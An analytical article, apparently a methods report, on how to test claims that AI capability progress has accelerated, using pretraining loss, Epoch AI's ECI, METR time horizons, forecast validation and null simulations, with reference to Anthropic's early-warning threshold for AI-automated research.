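A company could avoid some of these problems by tracking pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on a changing set of benchmarks. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026, in response to OpenAI's. But he pointed out that loss doesn't measure what models learn later, during reinforcement learning, when they practise tasks and training rewards success.

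The size of that gap is clear from figures in Kaplan's article that a Japanese news site, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), collected.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o1, the AECI rose by 15.5 points, about a year of progress on Anthropic's old trend, with no visible change in loss. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. A steady loss curve therefore can't show that a bend in the AECI is an artifact. Nor can a steady AECI show that a bend in the loss curve is an artifact, because a real improvement in pretraining could lower the loss before it raises any benchmark score.

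According to oaoage, Anthropic also objects that developers could shift the loss figure by changing the training set-up or evaluation format, and that a limit on loss could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. Anthropic wants to combine several measures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, which measures the cause directly instead of inferring it from a slope.

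Google DeepMind, by contrast, saw no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's article "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend. The company credited that score to more computing power and organisational investment.

Argon, like Mythos Preview, is a single model above the line, which could be an error, a jump or the start of a faster trend. Extra computing power could plausibly explain a jump, but it would also sustain a faster trend if the company kept increasing it at the higher rate. A steady index up to Argon doesn't exclude a growing contribution from AI, for the same reason that applied to Anthropic's rule-out test. In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive,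 had called the use of AI to help build newer AI a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

### False alarms and late alarms

When a slope can trigger a safety decision, waiting for more models reduces false alarms but delays true ones. Suppose the old trend is 14 points a year, a new model comes out every two months, and each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. A company could raise the alarm whenever one model scores more than 4.1 points above the old trend, which happens by chance 5% of the time. It could instead wait for two such models in a row.

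| Rule | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Average delay after the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| One high score | 26% | 4.2 months |
| Two high scores in a row | 1% | 6.9 months |

The stricter rule nearly eliminates false alarms but adds a wait of 2.7 months. At the doubled pace, models improve in that time by as much as they used to in 5.4 months, so the wait does the most harm when the alarm is real. The rule also prevents fewer false alarms than the table shows if models share errors, and a benchmark that inflates one model's score may well inflate the next one's.

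The better rule depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If responding too late would do ten times as much harm as responding to a false alarm, a response is worthwhile once the probability of real acceleration exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. That is far less certainty than a 5% significance test requires. If pausing training for no reason would do nearly as much harm as a late response, the company should wait until acceleration is about as likely as not. A first response that would do little harm if the alarm were false, such as bringing in outside assessors, makes sense at a lower probability than a pause. Anthropic follows a version of this approach by treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate.

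Anthropic's threshold makes the timing harder because it is meant to trigger early in a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. But the slope measures work that has already happened, and working out how much of that work came from AI takes even longer.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded quickly to METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all moved their forecasts for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The most aggressive of them had previously given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

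Anthropic's public statements changed more slowly. In August, it said that the speed-up from AI was considerable but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the confidential version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. Because the estimate was so close to 2, "about 2" would have been a more informative summary than "less than 2".

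In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this judgement on 5 November, almost four months later.

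## Checks to run before reporting a change in trend

An analyst can test most explanations for a bend with existing data. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, because if the bend disappears in a plot of the raw scores, there is no need to simulate it.

### Stating the claim in advance

Before looking at new scores, the analyst should write down the measure, the scale, the eligible models, the baseline period and the smallest slope ratio that would count as a change. For example, the highest ECI score has recently risen by 14 points a year, so an analyst who sets the ratio at 1.5 would predict a rise of at least 21 points in 2027. If the score rises by only 17 points, the prediction fails, even if another scale shows a bend.

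The baseline needs fixed dates, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out in a proposal to track companies' progress with the ECI. Suppose the pace of progress grows by 20% every year and the analyst always compares each year with the one before. The slope ratio stays at 1.2 and never reaches a threshold of 1.5, although the pace more than doubles in four years.

The paper also quotes Anthropic's threshold in full. The threshold compares the observed rate of progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, so even an unchanged trend could cross it if progress would have slowed without that help. A claim should therefore specify whether it compares current progress with past progress or with the progress expected now without that help.

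Analysts can no longer state a claim about 2024 in advance. For past trends, the best substitute is to report every combination of data and method they tried. A bend that appears in only a few of these combinations is weak evidence of a change in trend. Neither stating a claim in advance nor reporting every combination corrects a faulty index.

### Checking the data and the index

The next step is to plot every score without smoothing, add error bars and mark the dates of any index revisions. The claim is weaker if the bend appears only after smoothing, begins at a revision or consists of a single step. A clear bend on this chart doesn't prove acceleration, because a random walk can also produce one.

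The analyst then refits the index to a fixed set of benchmarks that separate models well both before and after the supposed break. If the slope ratio falls towards 1, the change in benchmarks probably caused much of the bend. But a fixed set can miss real progress in skills that only the newer benchmarks measure.

Corrections to individual benchmarks should also be checked. Epoch AI rescales scores on benchmarks with known errors so that the highest achievable score becomes 100%. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the first three tiers had an error rate of 43%. The correction raises a score of 20% to 35% and a score of 50% to 88%, widening the gap between them from 1.4 to 2.6 in log-odds. A change in the benchmark's estimated discrimination can absorb part of this widening, but not the extra stretching near the top. Refitting with a somewhat higher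 and a somewhat lower error rate would show whether the trend depends on the correction.

Next, the analyst varies the scale, the link function and the rule for selecting models, first separately and then together. Some of these choices matter much more than others. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible difficulty curve barely changed the strongest models' time horizons, while Ge and colleagues' choice of growth curve replaced a rapid rise through 2028 with a plateau. If a reasonable alternative brings the slope ratio close to 1, the analyst should report that the change depends on the method. Even if all the versions agree, the scores they share could still be faulty.

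### Removing models and replaying old data

A trend shouldn't depend on one model, so the analyst removes each record in turn and refits the line. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, removing any one of the 13 record-setting reasoning models, without replacing it with another model, gives a slope between 13.8 and 14.6 points a year. The slope for non-reasoning models is far less stable because it depends heavily on GPT-4's score. The recent pace is therefore fairly certain on this index, and most of the uncertainty in the slope ratio comes from the earlier pace.

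Removing models one at a time can't reveal an error they share, so the analyst should also leave out all of a developer's models at once, and whole families of benchmarks, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

Another check is to rerun the analysis on older vintages, which are copies of the data series as it stood at past dates, before later revisions. The claim of a change in trend is weak if the bend appears only in the newest vintage, or if earlier vintages often showed a break at their newest model that later disappeared.

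The 2024 bend holds up well under this check, since nine months of revisions hardly changed the gains before and after it. In the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the score rises by 1.5 points from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and by 26.7 points from there to Gemini 3 Pro. In the September 2026 vintage, the same gains are 1.4 and 25.5 points.

Gaps between the newest models are less stable. In Epoch AI's August 2026 data, Claude Fable 5 scored 4.7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7, but in September the gap was 6.6 points. All these versions of the data also predate the ECI's switch to a Bayesian model, so their agreement doesn't show that the bend would appear under a different method.

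### Comparing forecasts with later scores

Extra parameters don't automatically make a curve better at predicting the scores of models that don't exist yet. Four models set new records in the first half of 2026, so the fits to Epoch AI's December 2025 data can now be tested on new results. The table compares the four models' September scores with forecasts from three explanations of the December data. The random walk forecast starts from Gemini 3 Pro's score and rises at a constant 12.7 points a year, the average pace of the whole series.

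| Model | ECI score | Two joined lines | Single line | Steady random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 157.7 | 153.2 | 156.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 158.9 | 154.0 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.9 | 155.5 | 159.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.9 | 156.9 | 161.0 |
| Typical error | | 0.9 | 5.0 | 1.5 |

The single line did badly, with a typical error of 5.0, partly because it was already 3.1 points below the latest record in December. A constant pace with one jump in late 2024 had the same typical error. The joined lines did very well, which is good evidence that the faster pace continued.

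But a random walk with a constant average pace did almost as well. Four models, three of them from one company, are too few to distinguish errors of 0.9 and 1.5 points. The random walk did well partly because the series includes the burst of progress in early 2022. If the series starts at GPT-3.5, the random walk's average pace drops to 9.6 points a year and its typical error rises to 2.6. The test is strong evidence against a straight trend with temporary noise, but only weak evidence against a steady process with permanent shocks.

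Publishing dated forecasts makes this check easy to repeat. The predicted score on Epoch AI's September line was 165.3 for 3 September (90% interval 162.0 to 170.8). GPT-6 Astra, released around then, scored 166, though that figure may come from a later refit. The line reaches 169.9 at the end of 2026.

### Epoch AI's April 2026 study

The most thorough test of this kind is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which judged curves by their forecasts on four measures:

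- the ECI, starting with GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, version 1.1
- a mathematics index built with IRT from individual questions in MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock version of the AIME school competition and the MathArena collection
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, which asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with t as the time in years since the first observation.

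| Curve | Form | Can it slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | No |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Yes |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a breakpoint if BIC prefers it | Yes |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t), with c ≥ 0 | No |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², with c ≥ 0 | No |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | No |
| Exponential | a + b exp(ct), with c > 0 | No |
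| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | No |

For a rising series, the last five curves can speed up but never slow down, so the study was better at distinguishing kinds of acceleration than at detecting a gradual slowdown.

Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, predicted the later scores, then added one observation and repeated this. It calculated the errors for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main horizon before comparing the curves, so it could not pick whichever horizon favoured acceleration.

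Epoch AI checked which other curves came close to the winner by repeating the comparison with one observation left out at a time, or with a continuous tenth of the days left out in the daily series. A curve joined the "best-performing" group if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. With fewer than 20 observations, beating the winner once is enough. The group is deliberately broad, and Epoch AI describes the method as approximate, not as a formal significance test.

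The reasoning split gave the best forecasts across the three measures that showed acceleration, while the single line did best on WeirdML V2. Several other accelerating curves also forecast individual measures well, so Epoch AI did not settle on a precise growth rate.

Good forecasts are stronger evidence than a good fit to past data, but these forecasts aren't independent tests. A model released in late 2025 appears in the forecasts from many cutoffs, and nearly all of these forecasts concern the same change of pace. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's data and June 2024 for the ECI, but January 2025 for WeirdML V2. By then the first reasoning models had been out for four months, so the WeirdML test included no forecasts across the supposed break.

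### What the reasoning split assumes

The reasoning split did better partly because it uses information the other curves lack. A forecaster in June 2024 couldn't have fitted a line to reasoning models because no developer had released any, and someone had to notice later that they belonged in a separate category. Expanding-window validation tests a curve's fitted parameters, but it doesn't correct for hindsight in the choice of curve.

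Model type is also closely tied to release date. Even if all models followed one smoothly accelerating curve, separate lines fitted to the early and late ones would have different slopes. For example, if the scores at equal intervals are 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, a line through the first three has a slope of 2 and a line through the last three has a slope of 8, although all six scores lie on the same curve.

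The September update ties the reasoning label even more closely to release date. Epoch AI treats every model up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven named models, and every later model as reasoning. This rule puts Moonshot's Kimi K2, a July 2025 model without a reasoning mode, among the reasoning models. Kimi K2 scored 140.6, about 2.7 points above the non-reasoning line extended to its release date. One model is weak evidence, but it suggests that non-reasoning models may have started improving faster too. The split can't show this because the non-reasoning line stops in February.

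Epoch AI notes that developers also began using more computing power when running models and more reinforcement learning in training at about the same time. The split shows when the trend changed and by how much, but it can't separate these causes. Testing the same model with reasoning on and off would separate the immediate benefit of reasoning from other changes between generations, but not from the training that made the reasoning useful.

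### How independent the measures are

Agreement between measures is most convincing when they share few tests. The other three measures in the April study all overlap with the ECI. Epoch AI's later list of 59 ECI benchmarks includes METR's time horizons, WeirdML V2 and every source of the mathematics index except MathArena. An error in the FrontierMath scores could therefore distort the trend in both the ECI and the mathematics index.

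The overlap matters less for METR's time horizons, because they are only one of many results in the ECI. METR's software tasks and the mathematics questions have no tasks in common, so the agreement between those two measures is the most informative. But both use tasks with answers that a computer can check, and developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning on such tasks. Both measures could therefore be right about coding and mathematics even if progress did not speed up elsewhere.

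### WeirdML as a negative control

A negative control is a comparison in which the suspected cause should have no effect. WeirdML is one for Lewis's account of the 2024 bend, because no new tests join its series. Its trend is a straight line, which is consistent with that account.

But WeirdML could show a straight line even if the acceleration is real. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning may not have improved performance under WeirdML's tight limits on attempts and tools. It offered this explanation after seeing the result, and the explanation would need testing on other benchmarks with similar limits.

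A short record also weakens a finding of no break. Suppose a benchmark has four models from the year before the suspected break and eight from the 18 months after it, each with an error of 2 points on an ECI-like scale. If the pace doubled from 7 to 14 points a year, a test at the 5% significance level with a known break date would detect the change 63% of the time. The test would be 2.6 times as likely to find no break if the pace had stayed the same as if it had doubled. With errors of 3 points, it would detect only a third of doublings, and the ratio would fall to 1.4.

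A separate analysis, *WeirdML time horizons*, extends WeirdML's history slightly, back to GPT-4 in June 2023, 15 months before the first reasoning models. It fits one exponential to ten record-setting models, whose time horizons rise from about 24 minutes to 38 hours by February 2026. The doubling time is 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8. By contrast, METR's horizons took 18 months or more to double between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

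This makes it more plausible that progress on WeirdML was already fast before reasoning models arrived. However, language models estimated how long people would need for the tasks, so errors in those estimates could straighten or bend the trend line. Fitting a single exponential to ten points also doesn't show that a change of slope would fit worse. WeirdML is a reason to doubt that every skill sped up in 2024, but only weak evidence against a speedup in coding and mathematics.

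### Simulating steady progress

None of these checks shows how often steady progress would produce an equally impressive bend. A null simulation does. The analyst creates artificial data with no change in trend, runs the complete analysis on them and counts the false breaks:

1. Give each model a true capability on a straight trend, and add the normal differences between large and small models.
2. Keep the real release dates, including busy months and long gaps.
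3. Create benchmarks with realistic launch dates, difficulties and discriminations, and let each model take only the tests its real counterpart took.
4. Draw scores with realistic errors, including some that affect a whole family of models.
5. Fit the index, select the records, search for a breakpoint and apply the same rule for reporting a change as in the real analysis.
6. Repeat this at least a thousand times.

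Suppose a model with a true ECI of 145 takes a 100-question test with ARC-AGI's difficulty and discrimination. Its expected score is 48%, but luck would typically move the score by 5 percentage points and the estimated ECI by about 1 point. A simulation should use larger ECI errors for scores near the top of a test. In a simple model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while 95% implies 176 ± 4. That model assumes constant noise in the scores, which fits poorly at both ends of the scale, so the simulation should use errors estimated from repeated runs where possible.

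If 5% of simulations produce a false break, a thousand runs will usually estimate that share to within about 1.4 percentage points, while an estimate from a hundred runs could be off by more than 4 points. The analyst also needs to compare the size of the false breaks with the break in the actual data. A reported slope ratio of 1.85 is weak evidence of a change in trend if a fifth of the simulations with no change reach it.

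The analyst then repeats the exercise with progress that follows a random walk, using shocks whose size matches the unevenness of the observed series. A third version includes a true doubling in the speed of progress. The method's power is the share of those runs in which it detects the doubling. If power is low, finding no break is only weak evidence that the trend did not change.

Formulas can replace the simulation in a simple case based on the December ECI data. The case covers 16 quarters, with a breakpoint fixed in advance after the ninth. Progress either stays at 11.25 points a year or doubles from 7.5 to 15 at the breakpoint. Temporary errors are typically 3.1 points, the same as around Epoch AI's joined lines, and permanent shocks are 3.2 points a quarter, estimated from gains in the standing record. The slopes come from the joined lines for temporary noise and from average gains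 for the random walk.

| Reported as acceleration when the slope ratio is at least | Steady, temporary noise | Steady, random walk | Real doubling, temporary noise | Real doubling, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3% | 24% | 89% | 68% |
| 1.85 | 0.3% | 15% | 63% | 55% |

Steady progress would almost never produce Epoch AI's ratio of 1.85 if the noise were temporary, but it would about one time in seven if the noise followed a random walk, and more often if the analyst searched for the best date. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to 1.85 prevents many false reports but also means missing more real doublings. If most shocks are permanent, no threshold works well with only four years of data.

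This calculation leaves out benchmark selection and index fitting, which a full simulation would include. Even a full simulation can test only the faults the analyst thought to include. If new benchmarks gradually shifted from knowledge to reasoning, a simulation in which every test measures one general ability would never produce the resulting false break. The analyst should add each suspected artifact in a separate set of runs and see how large a bend it can create.

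### The synthetic test in Ho and colleagues

Ho and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind for the ECI method. In their example settings, 600 models come out at random times over ten years and 30 benchmarks become steadily harder. They test each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and keep only scores between 5% and 95%. The noise in capability is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, or roughly 1.2 ECI points.

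The method then estimates the models' capabilities, fits two lines to the frontier and searches for the breakpoint. It reports an acceleration if the slope ratio exceeds a threshold, without requiring a significance test.

With moderate noise and a doubling that affected every model, the method detected the change within two to three months. Detection took 4.1 times as long on average when noise was raised from half to four times the baseline level. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

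In simulations with no acceleration, the method still detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection at the average false-positive rate would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. This would raise a 20% probability of acceleration to about 40%.

The high false-alarm rate also makes the fast detection less impressive. Three months after the growth rate doubles from 0.55 units a year, a model would be only about 3.3 ECI points above the old trend. A rule that often reports acceleration when there is none will sometimes report a real one early by luck. This may help explain why the size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on how quickly the method detected it.

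The noise assumptions probably make the test too easy. The simulation assumes that shocks are temporary, releases are spread evenly in expectation, and every benchmark measures the same general ability. It therefore leaves out random walks and the change in skills that Lewis suspects. In the formula as printed, models released after the acceleration have no noise. If the code does the same, the new trend is easier to detect than it would be in practice.

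The real errors were consistent with a normal distribution under one statistical test, but three others rejected normality. Ho and colleagues call their detection method "ad hoc" and recommend it as a prompt for further investigation. The slope ratio on the real data was 1.95, just below their threshold of 2, so they would not have detected an acceleration under their own rule. The 38% applies to that rule and doesn't automatically apply to Epoch AI's December analysis, which compared the fits in other ways.

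### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An average slows as several tests near 100%, then speeds up | Saturation and gaps in difficulty | Fit an index with estimated difficulties |
| The bend starts when the index changes version | New tests, weights or graders | Score the same models on both versions |
| The bend appears in hours but not in log hours | Choice of scale | Plot both and keep the scale stated in advance |
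| A long plateau follows one high score | A lucky or misdated record | Remove that model and follow each developer's main releases |
| Growth stays high for exactly one averaging window | A single jump | Plot the unsmoothed scores |
| The slope ratio changes greatly with the starting date | A second break or noisy early scores | Vary the start and add another breakpoint |
| The bend begins with the newest model | Measurement error, a jump or a new trend | Replay earlier releases and test forecasts on later models |
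| Scores stay above or below the line for long periods | Permanent shocks or a missed break | Simulate random walks and use a break test that allows for them |
| Old scores move when new tests arrive | Revised difficulty or discrimination | Compare vintages |
| Two indices bend together | A real change, or shared tests and skills | Use a measure with few tasks in common |
| A short series shows no bend | Steady progress or low power | Simulate a real doubling |
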